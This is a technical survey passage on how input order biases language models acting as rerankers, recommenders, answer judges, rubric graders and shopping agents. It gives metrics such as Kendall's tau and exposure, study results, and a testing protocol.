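The rankings ABCD and ACBD agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Frohmann and colleagues rescale this to (1 − τ) / 2, which is easier to interpret because it is the share of pairs whose order differs, here one in six.

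Bito and colleagues use tau in three ways. They compare a model's rankings of a shuffled list and its exact reverse, they average tau between rankings over many random shuffles, and they compare the input order with the output order. If the input lists are random, tau between input and output should be zero on average, and a positive value means that the model tends to keep candidates in the order it received them. Reversal is a somewhat harsher test than shuffling because it reverses the order of every pair. With ten films, tau for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.67 under reversal and 0.71 between random shuffles.

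Kendall's tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. If only the first few results matter, the overlap in the top *k* between runs is a better measure. A good ranking score also doesn't guarantee stable decisions. Frohmann and colleagues compared five rerankers whose nDCG@10 scores differed by no more than 0.010. They shuffled the passages and looked at which ones scored above a fixed threshold. The overlap between these sets was 0.84 for the most stable reranker and 0.66 for the least.

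Exposure by position tests for position bias instead:

$$E_k(p) = P(\text{candidate reaches the top } k \mid \text{input position } p)$$

If the candidates are in random order and position has no effect on average, each input position should have an exposure of *k*/*K*. With 25 candidates and a top five, that is 20%.

Three imaginary rankers show why exposure and consistency are both necessary. Each receives the same 25 candidates in many random orders.

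| | Ignores order | Ranks at random | Copies its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the first position (top 5) | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Exposure of the last position (top 5) | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Average tau between runs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate of the top choice | 0% | 96% | 96% |

Exposure can't distinguish the first two rankers, and neither tau nor the flip rate can distinguish the last two. Real systems can behave like the random ranker. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* compared remedies and found that one calibration method flattened exposure but had an average tau below 0.13.

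The same paper introduces two measures of the preferences behind the rankings. Pairwise preference instability measures how much the relative ranking of two candidates depends on their positions in the input list. It divides the list into regions, such as head, middle and tail. Suppose *Goodfellas* ranks above *The Notebook* 90% of the time when *Goodfellas* is in the head and *The Notebook* is in the tail, and 40% of the time when they swap regions. If those are the highest and lowest figures for any combination of regions, the pair's instability is 0.5, the difference between them. The measure averages this over all pairs.

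Scores on this measure are not comparable between tests that use different numbers of orders. With three regions there are nine combinations, and the paper uses 20 orders per list, which leaves about two observations per combination. With so few, chance can produce very wide gaps. A ranker that ordered films at random would score close to 1 with 20 orders and close to 0 with many thousands.

Global preference inconsistency measures how much the runs disagree with the single ranking that fits them best. It is the share of runs that order a pair differently from that ranking, averaged over all pairs. If three runs return ABC, ABC and ACB, the best-fitting ranking is ABC. One run disagrees with it on one of the three pairs, so the inconsistency is 1/9, or 0.11. If the runs return ABC, BCA and CAB, then A ranks above B in two runs, B above C in two, and C above A in two. No single ranking can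 match all three majorities, and even the best one has an inconsistency of 4/9, or 0.44.

In the paper's comparison, these two measures and tau rank the four methods in the same order every time, so tau alone is probably enough for most purposes.

### Separating position from label

These measures can't separate position bias from label bias if the first candidate is always labeled "A". Removing the letters is an imperfect control because it changes the task. *GYROval* (2026) cites losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on a test of common sense when the letters are removed. The alternative is to keep the letters but change which position each one labels.

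Du and Liu developed a way to measure position bias in long lists of CVs. Each list has one CV that matches the job and 14 that do not, labeled "A" to "O". They began with the usual test, in which the matching CV moves through all 15 positions while the labels stay in alphabetical order. They scored models by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that equal 1 when the model ranks the matching CV first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on. A small model they had trained on such lists did well when the matching CV was first in the list.

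Shuffling the labels separately for each job isolated the effect of position. Each position then had a similar mix of letters over the whole dataset, so differences between positions couldn't come from the letters. The apparent advantage of first place disappeared, and the model did worse there than elsewhere. Most of its success with the first CV had come from the label "A". The model still had a considerable position bias, with scores differing by 0.21 between the best and worst positions.

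The effect of the label is harder to isolate, because swapping "A" and "C" to compare them in first place also changes the label in third place. Du and Liu avoid this by labelling the 14 other CVs with lower-case letters, always in the same order. They give the matching CV the capital letter being tested, place it in each position in turn, and take the average score as the model's preference for that letter.

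In this model, the effect of a label depended on its position. "A" worked best in first place, "D" in fourth and "G" in seventh, matching their places in the alphabet. The model had apparently learned to associate each letter with its usual position. Shuffling the letters therefore helps to find the cause of a bias, but the size of the bias in a real product should be measured with the product's own labels.

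The method also assumes that the tester knows the right answer. A tester who doesn't know it can still reverse or randomise the labels and count how often the chosen candidate changes.

Rating scales need a similar check. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) asks models to grade texts from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", then reverses the scale and converts the answers back before comparing them. In a separate test, it reorders only the worked examples in the prompt.

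### Separating order from noise

If a model picks its words partly at random, noise alone can change its answer after a swap. In the example with *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, swapping A and B would change the answer 54% of the time. But repeating the question in the same order would change it 34% of the time with A first and 49% with B first, or 41% on average, so most of the disagreement after a swap is noise.

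The remaining 13 points come from the order. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of picking A in the two orders, then

$$\text{disagreement between orders} - \text{average disagreement within orders} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

Here the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.43, and the square of their difference is 0.13. A tester who sees only written answers can therefore estimate how far the order shifts the probabilities by testing both orders, each more than once.

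Reading the probabilities directly is simpler if the model provides them. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* does this, so an identical prompt always gives an identical ranking, and any change in the ranking must come from the order of the items. But *GYROval* points out that commercial models rarely reveal the probabilities of the options. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model write its most probable token each time, removes most, but not necessarily all, of the noise.

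Repeating some requests unchanged is worthwhile even for a model that seems stable, because it shows how often noise alone changes the answer. *JEV versus LLMs* resent 493 requests to Jev unchanged, and the winner differed in 1.4% of them, far below the 8.5% to 8.8% after a swap.

### A short protocol

1. Collect a few hundred tasks from the real system, and keep its prompt, its labels and its way of reading the answer. With 400 tasks, chance moves a share near 50% by about 2.5 points.
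2. Show each pair in both orders. For a list of up to about 20 candidates, use a Latin square with shuffled columns. For longer lists, use 10 to 20 random orders.
3. Repeat one of the orders without any change, to measure the noise.
4. Match every answer to a candidate before comparing answers, and count unreadable answers separately.
5. Report one measure of position bias, such as the first-shown rate or exposure by position, and one of consistency, such as the flip rate or tau. If the right answers are known, add average and worst-case accuracy, along with the number of orders.
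6. If the system acts on a threshold or a shortlist, count how often the same candidates get through.
7. If some positions have an advantage, rerun the test with the labels in random order to find out whether the labels are responsible.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model or the wording of the prompt changes.

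## How much does input order change search and recommendation rankings?

When researchers shuffle a list of candidates, a language model not specifically trained for ranking usually changes the relative order of between one in seven and one in four pairs in its ranking. How much this affects the results users see depends on the system around the model, which controls the order of the candidates and which ones appear in the same prompt.

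### From retriever to reranker

A language model is too slow and expensive to go through a whole collection for every query. MS MARCO, which many of these tests use, has 8.8 million web passages. Search systems therefore work in two stages. A fast retriever selects perhaps 100 candidates, and a reranker, here the language model, puts them in a better order. BM25, a common retriever, scores passages by the query words they contain, while newer retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning. Recommendation systems work the same way, with a fast model of users' past behaviour picking the films or products for the language model to rank. Search retrievers list their best candidates first, so the prompt normally starts with those.

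Even 100 passages can be too many for one prompt. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model reranks passages 81–100, then 71–90, and so on up to 1–20. For *M* passages, a window of *w* and a step of *s*, the number of calls is

$$\frac{M - w}{s} + 1 = \frac{100 - 20}{10} + 1 = 9$$

Neighbouring windows share *w* − *s* places, here ten, so only the best ten passages in each window can move on to the next. To reach the last window, a passage that starts at rank 90 must finish in the top half of eight windows in a row, while one that starts at rank 15 must do so only once. The retriever's top ten go straight into the last window. If a relevant passage has a 95% chance of making the top half each time, its chance of reaching the last window is 95% from rank 15 but only 66% from rank 90.

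Position bias can accumulate from one window to the next. The ten passages kept from one window enter the next in places 11 to 20, behind ten that the retriever ranked higher. If the model favours early places, passages from deep in the list are at the same disadvantage at every step.

A model with perfectly consistent judgments would find the same top ten from any starting order, because none of those ten would ever drop out of the top half of a window. GPT-3.5's rankings depended heavily on the starting order. On 43 web queries, it scored 65.8 out of 100 on nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results, when the passages came in BM25's order. It scored 32.8 with that order reversed and 25.2 with a random order. BM25's own ranking, which GPT-3.5 was meant to improve, scored 50.6, about twice what GPT-3.5 scored from a random order.

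Later rerankers are much less sensitive to input order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* shuffled the input to RankZephyr, an open model trained partly on shuffled lists, and the model's scores fell by only 1.3 points on average across ten test sets.

Many current models can fit 100 passages in one prompt, but using a sliding window can still give better results. In *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), rankings written out by the model scored 45.3 with a sliding window and 42.8 with all 100 passages at once. A method that scores passages by the model's internal attention to them did worse with a sliding window, scoring 43.5 compared with 45.7 for all 100 at once.

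In every window except the last, which passages advance matters more than their exact order. *ReasonRank* (2025) therefore trains a reranker with a reward that includes the share of relevant passages in each window's top ten. *Generate to Accelerate* (2026) drops the fixed overlap between windows. It inserts a passage written by a language model into each window and advances only the candidates that rank above it, so more passages can advance from a window that has many good ones.

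### Order decides which passages compete

Each window has to wait for the one before it, which makes the method slow. Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026), in *Deal With It*, studied a faster design that splits 100 passages into five groups of 20, ranks all the groups at the same time, and sends the best four from each to a final call. If *n<sub>g</sub>* of the true top ten are in group *g*, the number lost before the final call is

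$$\sum_{g=1}^{5} \max(0,\; n_g - 4)$$

Splitting the passages in order puts ranks 1–20 in the first group, 21–40 in the second, and so on. If the retriever's first 20 include all of the true top ten, those ten land in one group, and six are lost because only four can advance. Dealing the passages out in turn instead gives the first group ranks 1, 6, 11 and so on. Every group then holds exactly four of the retriever's top 20, and all of them can advance.

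Clavié and colleagues calculated the average loss for a reranker with consistent judgments, assuming the true top ten are scattered randomly across the first part of the retriever's list.

| True top ten lie within the retriever's first | Lost with consecutive groups | Lost with dealing | Lost with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

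With Gemini 3 Flash reranking BM25 results, dealing documents across groups scored 57.6 on average over ten test sets, while splitting them into consecutive groups scored 54.9. On the eight sets also tested with a stronger retriever, the gap grew from 2.3 to 4.4 points, so consecutive groups fell further behind when the input order was better. Random groups scored 57.4 and the sliding window scored 57.9. Neither was clearly different from dealing, but the sliding window took about 13 seconds per query instead of 3.

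All of this can happen without position bias. A model that ignored the order inside its prompt would still lose good passages to an unlucky split, so the whole system can depend on input order even when the model does not.

### What happens when candidates move

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, gave GPT-3.5 a user's history and a list of 20 films or video games, including the one the user chose next. They tried that item in five positions, from first to last, and GPT-3.5 ranked it much lower when it was near the end of the list. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, compared pairs of passages in lists of 20 and found that the bias depended on the positions of both passages, so a single bonus or penalty for each position may not fully describe it. Their remedy, permutation self-consistency, merges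 the rankings from many shuffled prompts.

The models in those two studies are long out of date, but the effect persists. Bito and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on films and books, with lists of up to 30 candidates. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, fell as the lists got longer.

| Kendall's tau | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, random shuffles | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
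| Films, list and its reverse | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Books, random shuffles | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Books, list and its reverse | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

For 30 films, a tau of 0.51 means that two shuffles lead to opposite verdicts on about 107 of the 435 pairs.

Some of this disagreement is noise, because Llama generated its rankings with some randomness. One part of the study allows a rough estimate of how much. Bito and colleagues repeated the prompt without changing the input order, using lists of ten films that alternated between popular and obscure. Tau was 0.90, so noise alone changed the order of 5% of pairs. Reversing those lists gave a tau of 0.63, meaning 18.5% of pairs changed order, so most of the disagreement came from the input order.

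*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using the models' probabilities to avoid noise. On lists of 25 films or books, the rankings from two input orders disagreed on 15% to 21% of pairs (tau of 0.70 to 0.58). Llama-3.2-3B favoured films late in the prompt, putting them in its top five more often than films from early in the prompt, whether the list had 15, 25 or 50 films.

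*Ranked by Position* used the same base model but first trained it to rerank films. After this training, an irrelevant film's average output rank varied by 3.09 places depending on its input position, and the best input positions were a little after the start. Moving such a film to a favourable position improved its rank by 1.86 places on average, compared with 0.33 for adding the user's favourite genre to its description.

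The same base model favoured candidates in late positions in one study and early-middle positions in the other. Training probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also computed scores differently. One used the probability of each candidate's identifier, and the other used the average probability of the words in the candidate's text. A developer who changes the training or the scoring method would have to measure the bias again.

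Input order affects large models too. In *Reasoning to Rank*, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, ranked the right product higher when it came first in the prompt. The paper shows this result only in a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely. In *Ranked by Position*, Qwen3 rerankers did not become steadily less vulnerable to reordering as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

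The type of candidate seemed to matter more than the size of the model. Reordering had much larger effects on books and fashion from Amazon than on films, perhaps because the descriptions gave the rerankers less information. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, likewise suggest that models rely on position when they are unsure about the content. When they replaced every passage with an empty string, Qwen models still gave some of the numbered entries a higher probability than others. This test doesn't separate a preference for an entry's position from a preference for its number.

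There is less evidence on the strongest models of 2026. Clavié and colleagues tested several recent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, but they varied how passages were grouped and did not isolate the effect of order within a prompt. The closest evidence is on choosing rather than ranking. Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers. Input order probably still affects how the strongest models rank long lists, but the size of the effect is unknown.

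Whoever sets the order of the candidates, such as a seller or a client of a ranking service, can gain from these preferences.

### When is it sensible to favour the top?

If a good retriever has put the likely candidates first, their order is evidence, and a reranker that ignored it would be throwing information away. Bayes' rule shows how much weight the order deserves. For a passage at rank *k*,

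$$\text{odds of relevance} = \text{usual odds at rank } k \times \text{strength of the evidence in the text}$$

Suppose half of all passages at rank 1 are relevant, but only one in 20 at rank 20. Their odds of being relevant are then 1 to 1 and 1 to 19. If the text of the twentieth passage is ten times as convincing as that of the first, its odds rise to 10 to 19, which is still lower, so a model is right to favour the first passage. In a shuffled list, the two passages would start with equal odds, so the model should clearly favour the more convincing one.

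This calculation overstates how much the retriever's ranking adds, because that ranking came from the same text the reranker judges. The better the reranker judges the text, the less the ranking adds.

*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* tested rerankers on MS MARCO with 20 passages per query, placing the relevant one at different positions from 1 to 20. DebiasFirst, a reranker trained to counteract position bias, performed about equally well wherever the relevant passage appeared. RankZephyr, First and ListT5 did worse when it came late. However, RankZephyr beat DebiasFirst when the relevant passage was in the first three positions, and First and ListT5 beat it when the passage was in the first four.

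Whether a steady or a top-heavy reranker is better depends on where the relevant passages usually are. For example, a steady reranker might score 60 at every position, while a top-heavy one scores 66 in the first four and 55 elsewhere. The top-heavy one would then be better on average if the relevant passage is in the first four more than 45% of the time. A good retriever may well put it there that often, but a random order would do so only 20% of the time.

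The same study has an example of such a reversal. On MS MARCO queries, First scored 44.3 and DebiasFirst 43.7 with the input in the retriever's order, but First scored 42.1 and DebiasFirst 43.4 after shuffling. Favouring the top gave First only a small advantage in the retriever's order, and DebiasFirst had the higher average across ten test sets in both orders.

Models can also learn to rely too much on order. In the MS MARCO training lists, relevant passages cluster near the top. A version of the reranker trained on those lists without shuffling averaged 50.2 when tested in the retriever's order and 40.3 on shuffled lists. A version trained with random shuffling averaged 51.6 in the retriever's order and 49.8 on shuffled lists. Relying on order therefore did not help on average, even when the order was informative, though some of the improvement from shuffling may come from the extra training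 examples it creates.

The bias in *Ranked by Position* is even harder to justify as a sensible response to evidence. The relevant items were placed at random in the lists, so position gave no information about relevance. The reranker still favoured early-middle positions, which is not where any retriever puts its best results.

Sliding windows weaken the defence further, because most windows no longer follow a single ranking. The passage in place 10 is still in its original position, while the passage in place 11 is the best from the window below. The model has just ranked that passage above 19 others, so it may well be stronger than the one in place 10. A model that treats the whole window as sorted from best to worst will underrate the passage in place 11.

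In many systems, the input order isn't meant to show relevance. A news feed may list articles by date, and a search across several sources may merge results that have no common score. Hou and colleagues treat recommendation candidates as having no particular order. Even a retriever's ranking may be almost useless. For the Amazon books in *Ranked by Position*, the retriever's first 100 suggestions included only about 1.3% of the books that users later chose.

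The order of a user's history, by contrast, often carries information, since recent purchases may reveal what someone wants now. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made little use of this information. Shuffling the history barely changed the quality of its recommendations, although the order of the candidates did affect it. Pointing out the user's most recent film or game in the prompt improved the results.

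When a retriever's ranking is informative, a system can use it explicitly instead of relying on the reranker's position bias. Dealing uses the ranking to form the groups. A developer could also shuffle the candidates in the prompt, then add the retriever's score to the model's, with a weight chosen on real queries. If the candidates later come from a source whose order is uninformative, the developer can set that weight to zero.

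## How much does order change a model's verdict on competing answers?

A model that judges other models' answers usually receives a question and two answers in one prompt and replies with "A", "B" or "tie". Typical judges from early 2026 change about one verdict in ten when the answers swap places, and nearly half of their verdicts when the two answers are almost the same.

Leaderboards combine thousands of such verdicts into a rating for each model. A system that writes several drafts of a reply can have a judge pick the one to send. Developers also train models on the verdicts, using the judge's favourite as the "chosen" example and a worse answer as the "rejected" one. This saves the cost of human annotators but brings the judge's biases, including position bias, into training, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

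Using language models to judge competing answers became popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. Every judge in that study had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer.

### Consistency and fairness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software tasks. The judges compared each model's answer with a fixed baseline, seeing the pair in both orders. The baseline was an answer from the small model Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human's solution on DevBench.

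They first repeated some prompts unchanged. Most judges gave their most common verdict at least 85% of the time, so noise could not explain all the changes after a swap. They then measured position consistency, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, and preference fairness, which shows the direction of the bias. Their fairness formula looks complicated, but for two answers it reduces to

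$$PF = \frac{\text{pairs where the second answer wins both times} - \text{pairs where the first wins both times}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A judge that always picks the second answer scores 1, and one that always picks the first scores −1.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
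| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of the DevBench pairs when the two answers were swapped, almost always favouring the second answer. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second answer on one benchmark and towards the first on the other. When the prompt contained three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.76 to 0.68, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

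### Why close answers are the problem

The length of the answers had little effect on consistency, but judges were most consistent when one answer was much better than the other. Shi and colleagues cite a similar 2023 result from Wang and colleagues, whose judges changed their verdicts less often when the two answers' scores were further apart.

The two-way choice model predicts this. Take a judge that gives the first position a pull of 0.8, and vary how much better one answer is:

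| Advantage of the better answer | Same answer wins both times | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Some of the inconsistency in the top row is noise, since even an unbiased judge choosing at random between two equally good answers would give inconsistent verdicts half the time.

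The evidence from Shi and colleagues is partly circular, however, because they estimated quality from the judges' own verdicts. Their quality gap is the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and an inconsistent pair counts as half a win. If *w* is the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders and *l* the share it loses in both, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|w - l|}{2} \le \frac{\text{consistency}}{2}$$

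A gap of 0.4 is therefore impossible unless consistency is at least 0.8, whatever the judge is like.

A benchmark by LechMazur (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two lightly edited versions of the same story, which have to be close in quality. When the order was swapped, the median model changed its verdict in 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. On average, the models picked the first-shown version 63% of the time, so the changes were not just noise.

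### Judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest recent test in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released up to March 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off where a model had it. On MT-Bench, they measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a gap of 4.5 points, smaller than GPT-5.4's. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, so a judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be badly biased.

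Norman and colleagues also measured flip rates for 16 of the judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, compared with 25% to 50% in the earlier studies they cite. It was 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40%.

The choice model suggests that order matters less when the judge can detect a larger difference in quality between the answers. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct verdict about 96% of the time, so they could probably detect a clear difference. Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct verdict only 66% of the time, which left more room for position to affect its choices.

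A model that shows little position bias on one benchmark may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which had judges compare summaries of news articles, order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. In both orders, it picked whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on just one. The two studies also used different prompts, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

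### Order matters even with one answer

A judge can also grade a single answer against a rubric that describes what deserves each grade from 1 to 5. The rubric is a list of options, even though there is no second answer to swap.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models as rubric judges. Each judge graded every answer under ten orders of the rubric, the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Every grade appears equally often in every position, so a judge that ignores order would pick each position 20% of the time.

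They then tested whether order changes which answer wins. For each prompt, they ranked four answers by their average grade over the ten orders, and again by their grade under the usual 1-to-5 order. The table gives the results for summaries of news articles.

| Judge | Picks the first-listed grade | Picks the last-listed grade | Kendall's tau between rankings | Prompts with a different winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
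| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.67 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.72 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.73 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.85 | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.78 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.81 | 33.2% |

Across the three datasets with competing answers, tau was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the winner changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures may overstate the effect of order. Grades under the usual order are whole numbers, so several of the four answers will often tie, whereas averages over ten orders seldom do. Xu and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties, and some of the new winners may already have been tied for first. The figures could also understate the effect, because grades from two single orders could differ more from each other than either set differs from the average.

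The bias appeared with two, three, five and nine grades, and for five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five.

The order of the criteria also affects the grades a model gives. When a single prompt asked for separate grades for qualities such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list detectably changed its grades in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between a criterion's highest and lowest average grades across positions was 0.80 points.

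Averaging grades over the ten rubric orders improved their agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never detectably reduced it. The improvement was clearest for strongly biased judges. Reordering the rubric does not correct judges' other mistakes.

### How a judge with little average bias reverses rankings

GPT-OSS-120B has almost no average preference for any place in the rubric, yet its winner changed on 38.2% of prompts. Gemma-3-27B has the strongest preference and changed fewer winners. To see how this can happen, split the effect of order on a grade into two parts:

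$$s(a, \pi) = \mu(a) + b(\pi) + e(a, \pi)$$

As before, μ is the average over all orders. The term *b* is the amount that an order adds to every answer's grade, and *e* is the extra amount that it adds to this answer in particular. Subtracting the grades of two answers gives

$$s(a, \pi) - s(a', \pi) = \mu(a) - \mu(a') + e(a, \pi) - e(a', \pi)$$

The shared part *b* cancels out, so an order that raises every answer's score by half a point doesn't change the ranking. Only *e* can change the ranking, and *e* can be large even if it averages zero over many answers.

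For example, suppose one answer deserves a grade of 4.1 and another 3.9, and order typically moves each grade up or down by 0.3, independently of the other. If these shifts follow a bell curve centered on zero, the worse answer gets the higher grade about 32% of the time, but a test of average bias would not detect the problem.

### Leaderboards and single decisions

A leaderboard averages over many questions, so random shifts largely cancel out. Frohmann and colleagues compared a grader given several answers in one prompt with a grader given one at a time. On one set of 434 prompts, the multi-answer grader's score varied by 4.8 points over ten random orders, more than its average deficit of 3.1 points. But it trailed under all ten orders, and no order changed which grader led on any of the five datasets.

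Errors from position bias don't cancel out if some models appear in the favoured position more often than others. In the MT-Bench comparisons that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analysed, Claude v1's answers were shown second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B's were usually shown first. The judges favoured the second answer on average, which helped Claude v1 and hurt LLaMA-13B. The estimated bias was 0.165. If that is in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, the second of two equal answers would win 54% of the time. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) warns in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that ratings built from many verdicts can hide the biases in those verdicts.

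Tests of judge models can have the same flaw. RewardBench, a widely used one, always stores the better answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%, so Norman and colleagues randomised the order. To guard against position bias when comparing systems, researchers often run both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does this with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and counts the other pairs as ties.

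When a judge picks a single draft to send to a user, order effects don't average out. Frohmann and colleagues had models grade four to eight answers to a prompt, in groups of up to four, and took the best and worst as the chosen and rejected examples. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, two random orders gave different pairs 48.9% of the time. With the small model Qwen3-4B, they did so 87.7% of the time, not far below the roughly 96% that random grades would produce. Some of these changes occurred because reordering also changed which answers were graded together.

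Reordering the answers often changed whether Qwen3-4B's top choice was right. The model was tested with ten answer orders per prompt on the four datasets that mark each answer as right or wrong. For 65.4% of prompts, its top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others.

GPT-5.4 gave equal grades to nearly half of all pairs of candidates, so the tie-breaking rule also affects the result. The 48.9% figure comes from a rule that ignores input order. When ties went to whichever answer came first in the prompt, the pair changed 85.1% of the time.

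### Training on a biased judge's verdicts

When the order of answers is random, position bias mostly adds noise to the training labels. With a pull of 0.8, an answer that is better by 0.5 wins 61% of the time over both orders, instead of the 62% expected without position bias, but a developer needs about a third more labels to detect the difference equally well. With a pull of 4, that answer wins only 50.9% of the time, and the developer needs roughly 180 times as many labels as without the bias.

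A fixed order can cause a systematic error. If a developer always lists a cautious draft first and an adventurous one second, a pull of 0.8 toward the first position makes the cautious draft win 69% of the comparisons between equally good drafts. Collecting more labels does not change that. A model trained on these labels can learn that caution is better, because most of the winning drafts are cautious and its training data doesn't include the judge's prompt, which would show their order.

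With a rubric in a fixed order, the shared shift *b* does no harm if training only compares answers to the same question, but the part specific to each answer, *e*, remains. For example, if the fixed order makes a judge score answers with bullet points too high, the model being trained will learn to write more bullet points.

The effect on training has much less support from experiments than from arithmetic. Xu and colleagues did not train any models on their judges' grades and left that question to future work. Frohmann and colleagues came closer by training small graders on grades from their own base model. Some learned from grades given under a single order, and others from grades averaged over ten shuffled orders. The two groups' top-ranked answers were similar in quality, at 0.684 and 0.693 on a scale from 0 to 1. But reordering the answers changed the chosen and rejected pair 86.9%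 of the time for the graders trained on a single order, compared with 72.4% for those trained on averages.

In that experiment, labels that depended on one order did little harm to average quality but made the trained grader less stable. The experiment trained graders, not chatbots. It also did not isolate what happens when order is correlated with a trait such as caution, so the systematic error is still a prediction for these studies.

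## How much does order change what agents buy, whom they shortlist and which tools they call?

In one shopping experiment with AI agents, moving a product from the bottom row of a page to the top row increased its sales about as much as halving its price, for two of the three models tested. Position matters less when one option is clearly better, although a few small models choose almost entirely by position.

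Many of these tasks have no single right answer. Two hotels may both suit a traveller, and five weather services may all return the same forecast. Most of these experiments therefore measure how choices change with the order, not how accurate the choices are.

### Shopping from a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES. The agent receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and adds one to its basket, with instructions only to choose a good product for a typical person. The products are real Amazon listings, eight in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the team generated 500 scenarios, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored".

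They then fitted a conditional logit, the standard choice model for three or more options, in which each product *j* has the score

$$U_j = \beta_{\text{row}} + \beta_{\text{column}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_j) + \dots + \theta_j$$

The dots stand for the ratings, reviews and tags, and θ is the product's remaining appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e<sup>1.224</sup>, or 3.4. If *p* is the probability of selection in the bottom row, the probability in the top row is

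$$p' = \frac{e^{\beta} p}{1 - p + e^{\beta} p}$$

If Claude Sonnet 4 buys a product 10% of the time when it is in the bottom row, it would buy the same product 27% of the time in the top row.

The coefficients also show how often a model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. An unbiased model would choose each position 12.5% of the time.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
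|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
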